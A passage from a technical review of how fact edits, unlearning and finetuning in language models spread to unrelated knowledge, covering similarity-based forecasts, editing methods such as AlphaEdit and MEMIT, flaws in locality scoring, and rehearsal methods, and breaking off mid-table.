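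Topic similarity is still attractive because it is easy to compute. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) uses it to shorten testing after an edit by checking only the facts whose embeddings are closest to that of the edited fact. Su and colleagues found substantial damage in other subjects, so this kind of test would probably find many of the worst cases but miss some of the damage.

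### Gradients and hidden representations in fact editing

In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a similarity measure more closely related to how models are trained. For each of two facts, they calculated the gradient of the probability of its answer with respect to the model's weights. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine between the two gradients.

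Their tests included edits such as changing Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syria, after which the model should also say that he speaks Arabic. GradSim correlated strongly with how well the edited model produced such consequences, with a Pearson correlation (which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line) of up to 0.85. For facts that should have stayed the same, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change, so their headline result is evidence about generality, the spread an edit is meant to have, and provides little evidence about collateral damage.

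Two of the failures they describe do involve unwanted spread. Edited models also completed "Leonardo is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the original and negated sentences were very similar, so similarity inside the model can carry an edit to a sentence that means the opposite. When asked which language DiCaprio speaks, models often answered "Syria" again, and the gradient for that wrong answer was closer to the edit than the gradient for "Arabic" was.

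*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) links gradient similarity to collateral damage more directly, but it compares models rather than items. A grokked model has begun to generalise after training far past the point of fitting its data. In such models, the gradients for forget and retain examples overlapped less than at earlier stages of training, and unlearning did less collateral damage. Longer training also changes many other things, so the lower overlap may not be why the damage was smaller.

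A newer test compares gradients with hidden representations on the same edits. In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) measured similarity with CLaRE, the cosine between a model's hidden representations of two facts. They took the representations from one middle layer, the last one that earlier work had identified as storing facts. For each of three models, they chose 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and another fact, applied five editing methods, and measured how far the log-probability of the other fact's original answer moved. The table gives Spearman correlations with the size of that movement, averaged here over the five methods.

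| Model | Gradient similarity | Hidden-representation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| GPT-J | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.40 | 0.74 |

Similarity between hidden representations had the strongest correlation with the damage for every model and method. The correlations are probably higher than a developer would see in practice, because Baser and colleagues picked pairs with effects ranging from very small to very large, and a wide range tends to raise a correlation. Most randomly chosen pairs would show small effects that are harder to rank. The paper's figures for Llama 3 are also inconsistent. For a second outcome, the shift in the model's whole output, it gives correlations for hidden representations of 0.80 to 0.88 in one place and 0.62 to 0.71 in another. Even the lower range is above the 0.39 to 0.47 for gradients.

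They also measured how much the probability of each fact's answer changed, rather than harm, so increases count as much as decreases. That helps a developer who wants to know where to look, but it doesn't forecast which answers will become wrong.

### When similarity fails to forecast forgetting

The best evidence against similarity as a general forecast comes from two papers by Xisen Jin and Xiang Ren on forgetting during finetuning. In the later paper, *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024), they finetuned OLMo-1B separately on 85 tasks and measured how much the loss rose on about 140,000 documents from its pretraining data. They then correlated these increases with several measures of similarity between the task and the document. Every correlation was below 0.1 in absolute value.

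One of those measures was the dot product of a document's gradient with the actual change in the weights. In theory this is the best first-order estimate of the damage, but its correlation with forgetting was −0.003. The estimate probably failed because the model had already been trained on these documents or very similar text, and first-order estimates are least reliable for text a model has already learned.

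Forgetting was still quite regular. Jin and Ren explained more than half of the variation by giving each task one number for how much forgetting it causes and each document one number for how easily the model forgets it. For a new task, they measured forgetting on 30 documents, then used those measurements and records of earlier tasks to predict forgetting on the rest. This generally worked better than a predictor trained on the content of the texts, though often only slightly.

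These findings don't directly contradict those on unlearning. Su and colleagues trained the model against passages on one subject, so the change was likely to affect related knowledge. Jin and Ren's tasks were mostly exercises such as answering questions or summarising, and few of the documents would have been similar to any of them. Similarity may have varied too little to matter compared with how much the documents varied in fragility. Narrow safety training could resemble the unlearning study when it has a clear subject, such as refusing questions about one virus, or Jin and Ren's when it has none, such as adopting a more cautious tone.

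Their earlier paper shows how an apparently unrelated item can suffer. Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, corrected a mistake by the model FLAN-T5 on a multiple-choice question about research methods. Afterwards it wrongly judged that two questions about losing weight quickly were not duplicates. The correction had lowered the scores of the words "not" and "duplicates" by 3.38 and 3.78 in the context of the first question, where neither word was a plausible answer. About a tenth of this change carried over to the second question:

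| Candidate word in the weight-loss question | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| "duplicates" | −2.23 | −2.63 |
| "not" | −2.30 | −2.56 |

The answer flipped because the two candidates had been almost level. No comparison of the two texts' topics would have picked out this example.

Calculating the carry-over exactly takes too much computation, because it requires a separate pass through the model for every word in the vocabulary at every position in the answer. Jin and Ren instead trained a second model on records of what earlier corrections had made the first model forget. The dot product of the second model's representations forecasts forgetting, and it did so better than a simplified version of the carry-over formula, which failed on FLAN-T5. Similarity can evidently forecast this kind of forgetting, but the measure of similarity may have to be learned from past damage.

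### Accuracy and cost of the measures

The table below lists Spearman correlations for the three kinds of measure. Only the figures for gradients and hidden representations come from the same edits. Su and colleagues' figures for topic come from unlearning and measure a different outcome.

| Measure | Correlation with effects of edits or unlearning | Correlation with forgetting in ordinary finetuning | What it requires |
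|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.35 to 0.60 | −0.04 | The texts and, for the unlearning tests, a small embedding model |
| Hidden representation | 0.70 to 0.85 | 0.02 | A forward pass through part of the edited model |
| Gradient | 0.31 to 0.60 | 0.05 | A forward and a backward pass through the whole model |

In Baser and colleagues' tests, comparing representations took about 0.3 seconds and comparing gradients took 0.8 to 0.9 seconds. For Llama 3 8B, storing the representation of one fact takes 16 kilobytes, while storing a full gradient takes 32 gigabytes, as much as the model itself. A developer can therefore compare thousands of facts with each other using representations, which is impractical with full gradients.

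On this evidence, similarity between hidden representations is the best first choice for predicting damage from fact editing. It is less clear that this measure predicts damage from unlearning better than topic similarity does, because none of these studies compared the two on the same unlearning runs.

None of these correlations shows that overlap causes the damage, because shared wording could produce both. Two sentences built on the same phrase may have similar representations and respond similarly to an edit, even if the facts are stored separately. In GPT-J, the five facts in Baser and colleagues' collection with the most close neighbours all use stock phrases such as "the place of birth of" or "the name of the country of citizenship of". Baser and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is correlational.

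A developer can use a correlation between similarity and damage to decide what to test, whatever its cause. But pushing two representations apart before an edit will reduce the damage only if their closeness helps cause it. Experiments that change the overlap, such as those of Wybitul and colleagues, give more direct evidence of whether it does.

### Surprise as a forecast

Similarity concerns where an edit will spread, while Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, asked whether a property of the new text itself forecasts how far it will spread. They wrote 1,320 short texts, each ending in one of 12 keywords, and trained language models on one text at a time. After learning a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, a model also began to describe polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

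They measured this spread as the average factor by which the keyword's probability rose in other prompts on the same theme, such as colours. Of eight properties they measured before training, the best predictor was the probability the model already gave the keyword in its new context. The keyword spread to other prompts when that probability was below about one in a thousand, and hardly spread when it was higher. The pattern held in the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama families, and showing a model the text three times was enough to produce it.

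Each keyword appeared in 110 different texts, so Sun and colleagues could compare surprising and unsurprising contexts for the same word. That comparison rules out the explanation that rare words spread more than common ones.

The result fits the forecast that edits which contradict existing knowledge disturb more, but it doesn't confirm it. A keyword can be improbable because the text is false, fanciful or in random word order, and only false text contradicts what the model has learned. The measure of spread also tracks where the new word wrongly appears. It doesn't directly count lost facts, although the new word often displaced answers to which the model had assigned high probability.

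French's remark about large output errors can't fully explain the threshold either. With the standard loss, the error on the keyword's score is 1 minus its probability. That is 0.9 for a probability of one in ten, 0.999 for one in a thousand and 0.99999 for one in 100,000, so the initial error is almost the same in the last two cases. But the error lasts longer when the keyword starts out less likely. To bring the keyword's probability to one half, training has to raise its log-odds by 2.2 in the first case, 6.9 in the second and 11.5 in the third. This resembles McClelland's penguin example, in which the harm came from an error that persisted and kept changing shared connections.

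Sun and colleagues tested a related idea, that surprising texts spread more because learning them requires a larger change in probability. In PaLM 2, but not in Llama or Gemma, spread increased with how well the model had learned the text. The researchers describe the mechanism as unknown.

Unlike most work on similarity, this study includes an intervention. Sun and colleagues rewrote the 48 texts that had spread most so that they led up to the keyword gradually. For example, the new version of one text called a ripe banana a bright red-orange before stating that it is vermilion. The keyword became much more probable, and spread fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama. The models still learned the original statement.

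Some of this fall may come from selection, since texts chosen for their extreme results tend to give less extreme ones the next time. But simpler rewrites of the same kind of text reduced spread less, so selection probably isn't the whole explanation. The rewriting also added related words, which could have limited the spread in a way other than reducing surprise.

In a second intervention, Sun and colleagues changed the weight update instead of the text. After training, they cancelled the largest 8% of the weight changes and kept the rest. Spread in PaLM 2 fell by a median of 96%, while the model's memory of the text remained largely intact. When they instead kept only the largest 15% of the changes, both the memory and the spread remained. The largest changes were apparently enough for learning the text but not necessary for it, and they accounted for most of the spread. This agrees with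 the forecast that spread grows with the size of the change, although Sun and colleagues could not explain why the smaller changes retained the text with so much less spread.

For a safety edit, the natural counterpart is the probability the model already gives the answer the developer wants. A model is very unlikely to refuse a question it normally answers, so by this measure, teaching it to do so should spread more than teaching it a refusal it was already close to giving. Sun and colleagues found much weaker spread in prompts on other themes. They did not test refusals, but if their result carries over, the excess refusals should fall mainly on questions of the same kind as the target.

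## Trials of methods that rewrite single facts

Model editing directly tests several forecasts, because each edit has one small target and its formula indicates where the change should spread. Researchers have also made thousands of edits to the same model, which shows whether damage builds up gradually or appears suddenly.

### How a benchmark scores an edit

CounterFact, one of the two standard benchmarks, consists of deliberately false edits. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, follow one that moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to New York. Three prompts test the result:

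- Reliability: "Eiffel Tower is located in" should now lead to "New York".
- Generality: "Eiffel Tower stands in" should lead to "New York" too.
- Locality: "The Louvre Museum is located in" should still lead to "Paris".

The locality prompts are close neighbours of the target, since they cover the same kind of fact and share its old answer. ZsRE, the other standard benchmark, uses ordinary questions with true answers, and its locality questions are unrelated to the edit.

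Researchers mark these prompts in two ways. Lenient marking requires only that the model give "Paris" a higher probability than "New York". Strict marking requires the expected answer to be the model's first choice out of its whole vocabulary. Before any edit, Llama 3 8B scores 89% on CounterFact locality under lenient marking and about 21% under strict marking, so a locality score means little unless it is compared with the unedited model's score.

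### From a penalty to a projection

ROME writes one fact into one layer. Its 2023 successor, MEMIT, writes thousands of facts at once and divides the change among several layers. MEMIT minimises the error on the new facts plus a penalty for changing the outputs for a sample of ordinary keys, so edits don't have to succeed exactly. A heavier penalty preserves more of the existing outputs but weakens the edits.

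Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced the penalty with a restriction on where the weights can change:

1. Run about 100,000 facts from Wikipedia through the model and record their keys. These are the protected keys, and together they form the matrix K₀.
2. Split K₀K₀ᵀ into its eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions. The eigenvalue of each direction measures how strongly the protected keys use it.
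3. Treat every direction with an eigenvalue below 0.01 as unused. Build a matrix P that keeps the part of a key lying along the unused directions and deletes the rest.
4. Allow only weight changes of the form ΔP. For a protected key k, Pk is practically zero, so the output (W + ΔP)k is practically the same as Wk.
5. Choose the Δ that gives the new facts their values, with small penalties on the size of the change and on disturbing earlier edits.

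P doesn't depend on the edits, so a developer calculates it once and reuses it.

A small invented example shows what this does to other keys. Suppose keys have three entries and every protected key has a zero in third place, so the only unused direction is (0, 0, 1). The target key is (0.6, 0, 0.8). Leaving out the penalties, the leaks are:

| Other key | Protected | Leak with the plain update | Leak with the projection |
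|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | Yes | 0.60 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0, 0.6) | No | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| (0, 0, 1) | No | 0.80 | 1.25 |

The edit no longer leaks onto the protected key. But it now acts only through the part of the target key that lies along the unused direction, so the weights there have to change more, and an unprotected key along that direction receives more than the intended change. If the target were (0.995, 0, 0.1), the key (0, 0, 1) would receive ten times the intended change. The penalty on size prevents such extremes by weakening the edit. Kortge's novelty rule had the same problem with familiar inputs.

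### Why the protection wears out

Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that K₀K₀ᵀ usually has no zero eigenvalues, so protected keys make weak use of even the directions that the cut-off treats as unused, and each edit slightly changes the outputs for those keys. Over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, they found that the total change in these outputs kept growing and was often larger with AlphaEdit than with MEMIT, which has no projection. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) adds that the unused directions are estimated from a finite sample of keys, so nothing guarantees protection for knowledge outside that sample.

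*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the directions with the least variance, which AlphaEdit relies on, drift rapidly as edits accumulate. A projection calculated before the first edit therefore becomes less accurate as more edits are made.

Liu, Liu and Li's method, BetaEdit, restores MEMIT's penalty and recalculates the projection every 1,000 edits so that it covers earlier edits too. They tested it on CounterFact, made one edit at a time and scored the results strictly. After 5,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, reliability was zero for AlphaEdit and 89% for BetaEdit. BetaEdit's reliability was 73% after 10,000 edits. Without either change, BetaEdit also scored zero at 5,000.

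The same paper contains an unusually clean test of overlap. Liu, Liu and Li took the key from the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is", instead of the last token of the subject, which differs from fact to fact. This made the keys of different edits much more alike. After 300 edits to Llama 3 8B, reliability was 55% with prompt keys and 97% with subject keys. After 2,000 edits, it was 0% with prompt keys and 96% with subject keys. This supports the forecast that damage grows with overlap. It is also a warning for safety edits, because a category of requests that a model should refuse has no single subject to supply a distinctive key.

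### The reproduction of AlphaEdit

Suresh and Hariharan first repeated the original experiment, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100 to each of three models, and got nearly the same scores for reliability, generality and locality. They then continued to 10,000 edits and added a fourth model. The table shows reliability, then locality, on CounterFact as percentages, with lenient marking.

| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
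|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8 / 89.5 | 99.3 / 69.0 | 49.0 / 49.5 | 69.4 / 52.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 / 78.1 | 99.5 / 66.1 | 49.2 / 51.3 | 48.5 / 51.8 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 / 83.4 | 99.8 / 75.7 | 48.3 / 51.4 | 97.8 / 62.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 / 87.1 | 97.5 / 66.5 | 48.2 / 46.7 | 47.5 / 44.9 |

After 2,000 edits, a number at which the method still works well, generality was between 91 and 96%, but locality had already fallen by 8 to 21 points. On ZsRE, where the locality questions are unrelated to the edits, locality didn't fall at all in the three original models. This fits the prediction that edits do more damage to facts that overlap with them, though the two benchmarks also differ in whether the edits are true.

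Guessing between two answers gives 50%, so the scores at 5,000 edits mean that these models had in effect stopped distinguishing the new answer from the old one. GPT-J's apparent recovery at 10,000 edits is hard to believe, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether it is an artefact. GPT-J's score at 5,000 edits may be wrong instead, because Liu, Liu and Li measured a reliability of 96% for AlphaEdit on GPT-J after the same number of edits, with stricter marking. For Llama 3 8B, both groups found a collapse by 5,000 edits.

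Suresh and Hariharan also tested general abilities. Llama 3 8B's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell sharply after about 5,000 edits, from above 0.8 to below 0.1. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that merely sound dangerous, the model's performance held steady until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. None of the edits concerned refusals, so this is a case of factual edits damaging safety behaviour. But the model was losing other abilities at the same time, so the drop doesn't show that refusals are especially vulnerable.

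Among newer models, Qwen2.5-3B reached 99.8% reliability and lost only 4 points of locality. The failures on two others provide little evidence about interference. Gemma 2 2B reached 45% reliability, probably because it rescales the output of each MLP, which distorts the change the formula calculates. On Phi-3, the test gave nearly random answers before any edit.

### Gradual damage and sudden collapse

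*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* provides the most detailed curves for testing the forecast about long series of edits. For Qwen3-8B, edited one fact at a time with the joint-equivalent form of MEMIT and marked strictly, the CounterFact scores were:

| Edits | Reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 |
| 4,000 | 96.1 | 52.6 | 10.1 |
| 7,000 | 94.2 | 50.5 | 9.4 |
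| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 |

Reliability declines slowly and almost linearly, by about 0.8 points per 1,000 edits. The locality scores are very low, but in the *BetaEdit* experiments the smaller Qwen3-4B scored only 14 to 15 before any edit. If Qwen3-8B started from a similar level, it lost perhaps a third of its score.

Other ways of calculating the edits end in collapse. According to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, methods that ignore earlier edits typically fail within a few hundred edits. MEMIT with protection for earlier edits lasted for thousands. At around 6,000 edits, the edited weights grew explosively, and the edits and the model's general abilities failed together.

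The sharp limits seem to come from feedback between edits. They are not limits on what the model can hold, since the joint-equivalent method passed 10,000 edits with no sign of one. The usual methods compute each fact's key and value using weights that earlier edits have already distorted, and larger weights can produce larger keys and larger corrections. The joint-equivalent method can avoid this by computing keys and values with the original weights. Kanerva's Sparse Distributed Memory fills up without this feedback, so it is a poor model for this kind of collapse.

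The arithmetic of Kanerva's memory does seem to predict the shape of the early decline correctly. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaEdit*, measured how much the other edits in a series disturb the output for each edited fact, which they call noise. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B, reliability fell as the noise rose, then dropped steeply once the noise passed a certain level. Kanerva's arithmetic likewise predicts that errors rise suddenly as noise builds up smoothly.

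Their formula also separates two causes. For a fact with key k, the noise is a sum of terms of the form

(leak of edit i onto k) × (leak of edit j onto k) × (overlap between the changes i and j make to the output).

Cao and colleagues confirmed that AlphaEdit's leaks are much smaller than MEMIT's. AlphaEdit still degraded in their experiments, so they also forced each new edit's output change to be nearly perpendicular to those of earlier edits, which improved reliability. This constraint suits unrelated factual corrections, but it would probably not work for a series of edits that all teach the same refusal, because those edits are meant to produce the same output change.

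*HiEdit* (2026) picks different layers to edit for different facts. It shows correct answers after 20,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, though only in selected examples.

A single edit can also make a model collapse. Benz and colleagues used ROME to edit a model so that it placed China in Antarctica, and its perplexity became 50 times higher. This kind of collapse occurs when the subject is a single token at the very start of the prompt. In these cases, the denominator in ROME's formula was about a thousand times outside its normal range, and so was the size of the weight change. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work that traced such failures to ROME's use of two inconsistent kinds of key. These failures come from a flaw in ROME, so they are not evidence of a capacity limit.

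### What locality scores miss

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, argue that the usual tests of locality wrongly compare the edited model's answers with an answer key, since locality concerns whether the model has changed.

On ZsRE's locality questions, the unedited Llama 3 8B agreed with the answer key only about a third of the time. Strict marking gave it a score of 0.5% even on those questions, because it worded the answers differently. A common alternative supplies the correct answer one token at a time and counts how many tokens the model would have predicted. This rewards fluency, because after "Massachusetts" a model is likely to predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. On the questions where the model disagreed with the answer key, it still got 38% of the tokens right. Lenient marking can miss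 changes, because it detects one only if the model comes to prefer one particular wrong answer.

Their alternative compares the model's probabilities before and after editing for the first token that follows the question, so it needs no answer key. One version uses the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The other uses the share of the k most probable tokens that stay the same.

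To compare the measures, they varied the weight of MEMIT's penalty by a factor of 10,000. With a weaker penalty, lenient locality on CounterFact fell from 89.7 to 87.1%, which a reader would take for no real change, while the share of questions whose most probable token stayed the same fell from 95 to 74%. They then made 2,000 edits in a single batch with each of ten methods. The table shows the ZsRE results for five of them.

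| Method | Reliability | Locality by tokens predicted | Same most probable token |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEdit | 92.7% | 48.0% | 13.8% |
| PMET | 93.2% | 47.8% | 13.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 90.8% | 45.3% | 32.6% |
| MEMIT | 92.3% | 43.3% | 46.0% |
| WISE | 40.6% | 39.3% | 53.1% |

AdaEdit and PMET fell from first and second place to eighth and ninth, and AlphaEdit fell from third to seventh. WISE came first mainly because it changed so little. Its reliability was barely above the 38.1% the model scored without any edit. The new rankings were much more consistent between the two benchmarks.

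All five edited models scored higher on the old measure than the unedited model, which scored 38.6%, most likely because they learned the benchmark's format from 2,000 short answers. This is also a problem for the new measure, which counts a harmless change in how an answer begins as damage. A 46% match therefore doesn't mean that MEMIT destroyed half of the model's other knowledge. The actual spread of the edits is probably between the two measures' estimates, and the old measure certainly understated it.

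Tests of factual recall alone miss some of the damage that edits cause. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B with a cautious form of LoRA. The model's MMLU score stayed at 62.75%, but the edits lowered its accuracy from 59% to 47% when it was given correct, outdated and misleading documents about facts that no edit had touched. Random weight changes of the same size had almost no effect on how well it judged documents. In three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand tried, MMLU fell to the level of guessing while reliability stayed at 100% and locality looked normal. One of the three was AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B, but Anand estimated the protected keys from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have weakened the protection.

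### Consequences that an edit does not reach

A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in New York should also place it in the United States and give dollars as the currency for tickets. Two benchmarks from 2023 test whether edits carry over in this way. RippleEdits checks facts that follow from an edit, and MQuAKE asks questions that combine an edited fact with others. On both, methods that got models to recall the edited fact well often failed on its consequences.

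Interference theory gives a reason to expect this. Spread depends on the overlap between keys, not on whether one fact follows from another. An edit therefore changes a consequence correctly only if the question about it activates a key close to the target's and the new value happens to contain the right information. A question about ticket prices at the Eiffel Tower meets the first condition, but the editor chose the new value to produce the words "New York", and it may contain nothing about dollars. Likewise, editing DiCaprio's citizenship changed the model's answer about which language he speaks to "Syria" instead of a language.

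Reversed questions fail the first condition. "Which famous tower stands in New York?" doesn't mention the Eiffel Tower, so it doesn't activate the edited key. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, explain that ordinary language models read from left to right, so the key at the subject contains nothing about the words that follow. They worked with diffusion language models, which fill in masked words using the text on both sides, and stored each fact twice, once under its subject and once under its new object. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from 22% to 63% in one model and from 20% to 84% in another, while published editors designed for ordinary models gained less than three percentage points. The reverse direction worked once the editor stored it as a separate edit, as a theory based on keys predicts.

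Edits can fail even when a model is asked about the edited fact in an ordinary way. For *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Yang, Sun and colleagues built QAEdit, a benchmark of real questions that models had answered wrongly. They edited in the correct answers and then asked the questions normally. Six methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average on Llama 2 7B, whereas earlier papers had reported about 96%. Conventional tests supply the preceding words of the correct answer as the model predicts each word, and they cut off the output at the correct answer's length. An edited model left to stop by itself might give the correct name and then repeat it or add something false. For ROME on Llama 3 8B, letting the model stop by itself was enough to reduce success from 95% to 48%.

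QAEdit is weaker evidence of too little spread than these figures suggest. Averaged over three models, success under realistic conditions was 39% for the original questions and 35% for rewordings, so edits usually failed even without rewording. Yang and colleagues also did not test the edits' logical consequences. After 1,000 edits in sequence, success averaged about 10%. In a shorter run with MEMIT, they retested the first 20 edits after each new batch of 20, and success on them fell steeply, so later edits were overwriting earlier ones. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found that finetuned vision-language models retained recent edits considerably better than early ones.

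### Over-attention to the edited subject

Wang and colleagues added two types of locality prompt that mention the subject of the edit, which the usual ones don't. The first type is about another property of the subject, as in "The color of Eiffel Tower is". The second type puts the edited fact before a prompt about a neighbour, as in "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in". They made single edits to GPT-J, using 1,683 facts, and marked the answers leniently.

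| Method | Neighbour alone | Neighbour after the edited fact | Other properties of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 82% | 62% | 80% |
| ROME | 79% | 30% | 12% |
| MEMIT | 83% | 31% | 17% |

The ordinary test showed almost no harm from the edits. But when the prompt included the edited subject, a single edit made the model say that other landmarks, and even colours, were "New York".

Wang and colleagues traced much of this to attention. After an edit, some attention heads in the middle and upper layers gave far too much weight to the last token of the subject. The more weight they gave it, the more probable the wrong answer became, with correlations of about 0.5. Wang and colleagues then ran the edited model with the original model's attention weights in ten consecutive layers. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 54% in one of the two tests and 90% in the other, which is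 good evidence that the excess attention helped cause the wrong answers.

A theory of stored keys can explain part of this. The color question contains the edited subject, so it activates nearly the same key as the target and should receive nearly the whole change. The model answers the Louvre question wrongly even though the Louvre's own key may not overlap with the target's and its stored value may be intact, because attention brings in the new value from the previous sentence. Measuring the overlap between the two keys would not predict this error.

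Wang and colleagues reduced the damage by penalising changes in the affected attention heads while calculating the edit. Scores on the two tests improved by up to 131% and 296%, with almost no loss of reliability. They tested only edits to facts. If the same damage occurs with refusals, a model edited to refuse questions about one virus might answer a question about hand-washing asked on its own, but refuse the same question in a conversation that has already mentioned the virus.

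## Trials of rehearsal, from small networks to language models

Methods such as AlphaEdit protect retained facts by restricting how the weights can change. Most unlearning methods instead use rehearsal, training on some of the retained material during the edit. Simulations from the 1990s clearly show that rehearsal limits damage. The idea that rehearsing items close to the target works best is more recent, and the evidence for it is more mixed.

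### The case for slow, interleaved training

In 1995, McClelland and colleagues proposed complementary learning systems theory to explain why people with damage to the hippocampus, deep in the brain, struggle to form new memories of facts and events. These people also lose the more recent of their memories from before the damage, in some severe cases going back 15 years or more, but keep older ones. According to the theory, the hippocampus stores an experience quickly and then replays it to the neocortex, which changes its connections only slightly each time.

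The reason for learning slowly comes from connectionist networks, which discover what many items have in common if they learn each one gradually and in alternation with the others.

The 1995 paper compared two ways to teach a network about the penguin. Focused learning trained it on the penguin alone and damaged its knowledge of other animals. Interleaved learning mixed the penguin with familiar items, and the network gradually learned the new facts without such damage.

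A safety edit trained only on its target set is a case of focused learning. But full interleaving would mean retraining the network on all its old material for every change, which for a language model amounts to repeating its pretraining. Researchers therefore went on to study how much of the old material needs to be repeated.

### Pseudo-rehearsal

Anthony Robins introduced pseudo-rehearsal in 1995 for cases where the old material is no longer available. In *Solutions to the Catastrophic Forgetting Problem* (1998), Robins compared it with real rehearsal in a network with three or four hidden units that learned to reproduce four measurements of an iris flower, such as petal length. The network first learned 30 flowers of one species and then 20 of another, one at a time.

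To test real rehearsal, Robins trained the network on each new flower together with five earlier ones, chosen at random again for every pass. Training stopped once the network had learned the new flower, whether or not it had fully relearned the old ones. This was enough to preserve its performance on the original 30. Robins concluded that rehearsal should be "broad" but doesn't need to be "deep".

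Pseudo-rehearsal replaces the earlier flowers as follows:

1. Feed the network a random input.
2. Record whatever output it gives. The input and output together form a pseudo-item, even if the output is wrong.
3. Repeat this until there are 128 pseudo-items.
4. Train the network on the new flower and five pseudo-items, drawn afresh for every pass.
5. Make a new set of pseudo-items before the next flower.

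After the network learned 20 new flowers, its error on the original 30 was about 2% of the error without rehearsal and was rising only gradually. Robins reports that both real rehearsal and pseudo-rehearsal effectively eliminated catastrophic forgetting in this test.

A pseudo-item is a sample of the function the network computes, so training on many of them preserves that function. Robins expected this to work well if the network generalises smoothly from its training data, and less reliably if it doesn't. Robins noted that rehearsal makes the hidden patterns somewhat sharper. Rehearsal may therefore work partly by reducing overlap, which French tried to do directly.

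The method doesn't transfer easily to unlearning in a language model. A random string of tokens looks nothing like ordinary text, so the model's response to it may have little to do with the knowledge a developer wants to keep. The recorded outputs also come from the model before the edit, so some could contain the knowledge the developer wants to remove, and rehearsing those would preserve it.

### Rehearsing what is similar

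McClelland and colleagues argued in 2020 that a network can learn with less rehearsal when its knowledge has a branching structure. If a new item overlaps with only one branch, such as birds, training can interleave it mainly with known items from that branch. They called this similarity-weighted interleaved learning and demonstrated it in a linear network with one hidden layer.

*Learning in deep neural networks and brains with similarity-weighted interleaved learning* (Saxena, Shobe and McNaughton, 2022) gives two figures for the saving in that demonstration, 2.5 times fewer item presentations and 40% fewer items. These don't agree. 2.5 times fewer leaves 40% of the original number, so the second figure was probably meant to be 40% as many. The paper also reports that the 2020 work found no similar effect with more complex data.

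Their own experiments did find one. They trained a linear network to recognise eight types of clothing and accessories in small photographs, then taught it to recognise boots. To measure how similar each old class was to boots, they averaged the last hidden layer's activations for each class and calculated the cosine between that average and the one for boots. Sneakers and sandals were the most similar. The table shows accuracy on new photographs after training under five conditions.

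| Training | Images per pass | Boots | Sneakers and sandals | Other old classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boots only | 6,000 | 100% | 1% | 3% |
| All images of every class | 54,000 | 93% | 88% | 84% |
| Small sample, all classes equal | 350 | 82% | 91% | 84% |
| Small sample, old classes weighted by similarity | 350 | 94% | 91% | 84% |
| Same number of boots, old classes equal | 350 | 93% | 79% | 80% |

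The last two rows give the fairest test of weighting by similarity, because both samples had the same number of boots and the same total number of images. Weighting by similarity raised accuracy on sneakers and sandals by 12 percentage points. The sample with all classes equal had fewer boots, so its lower accuracy on boots is not evidence about how to choose old items.

Saxena and colleagues obtained similar results with a six-layer network that classified colour photographs. Learning "cat" took 6 passes of 2,400 images with weighted rehearsal and 10 passes of 45,000 with full rehearsal, so weighted rehearsal needed about 31 times fewer presentations. For "car", it needed 45 times fewer, with 6 passes of 2,000 images instead of 12 passes of 45,000. Cars resembled three of the known classes and cats resembled five, which fits the idea that an item that resembles fewer known classes needs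 less rehearsal. But two new classes are a small sample, and cats may be harder to recognise for other reasons.

These experiments support rehearsing similar items more often. They don't show that a developer can leave out dissimilar items, because the weighted sample still drew on every old class. When the network trained on boots alone, accuracy fell faster on sneakers and sandals than on dissimilar classes, but the network eventually lost nearly everything it had learned, and accuracy on the dissimilar classes fell to 3%.

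### The retain set as rehearsal

Unlearning usually minimises a sum of two losses:

total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss.

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the target, and the retain loss falls as the model gets better on the retain set. λ sets the balance between the two losses. The retain term is rehearsal in Robins's sense.

A common variant penalises the KL divergence between the model's current output probabilities on the retain set and those it gave before unlearning, instead of training on the set's correct text. This lies between rehearsal and pseudo-rehearsal, because the inputs are real but the targets are the model's own earlier outputs.

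Rehearsal of this kind can do surprisingly little. Xu and colleagues tried to remove facts about well-known people, such as Stephen King, from Llama 3 8B. The scores below, out of 100, measure how much of the correct answer the model still gives.

| Method | Target facts | Neighbouring facts |
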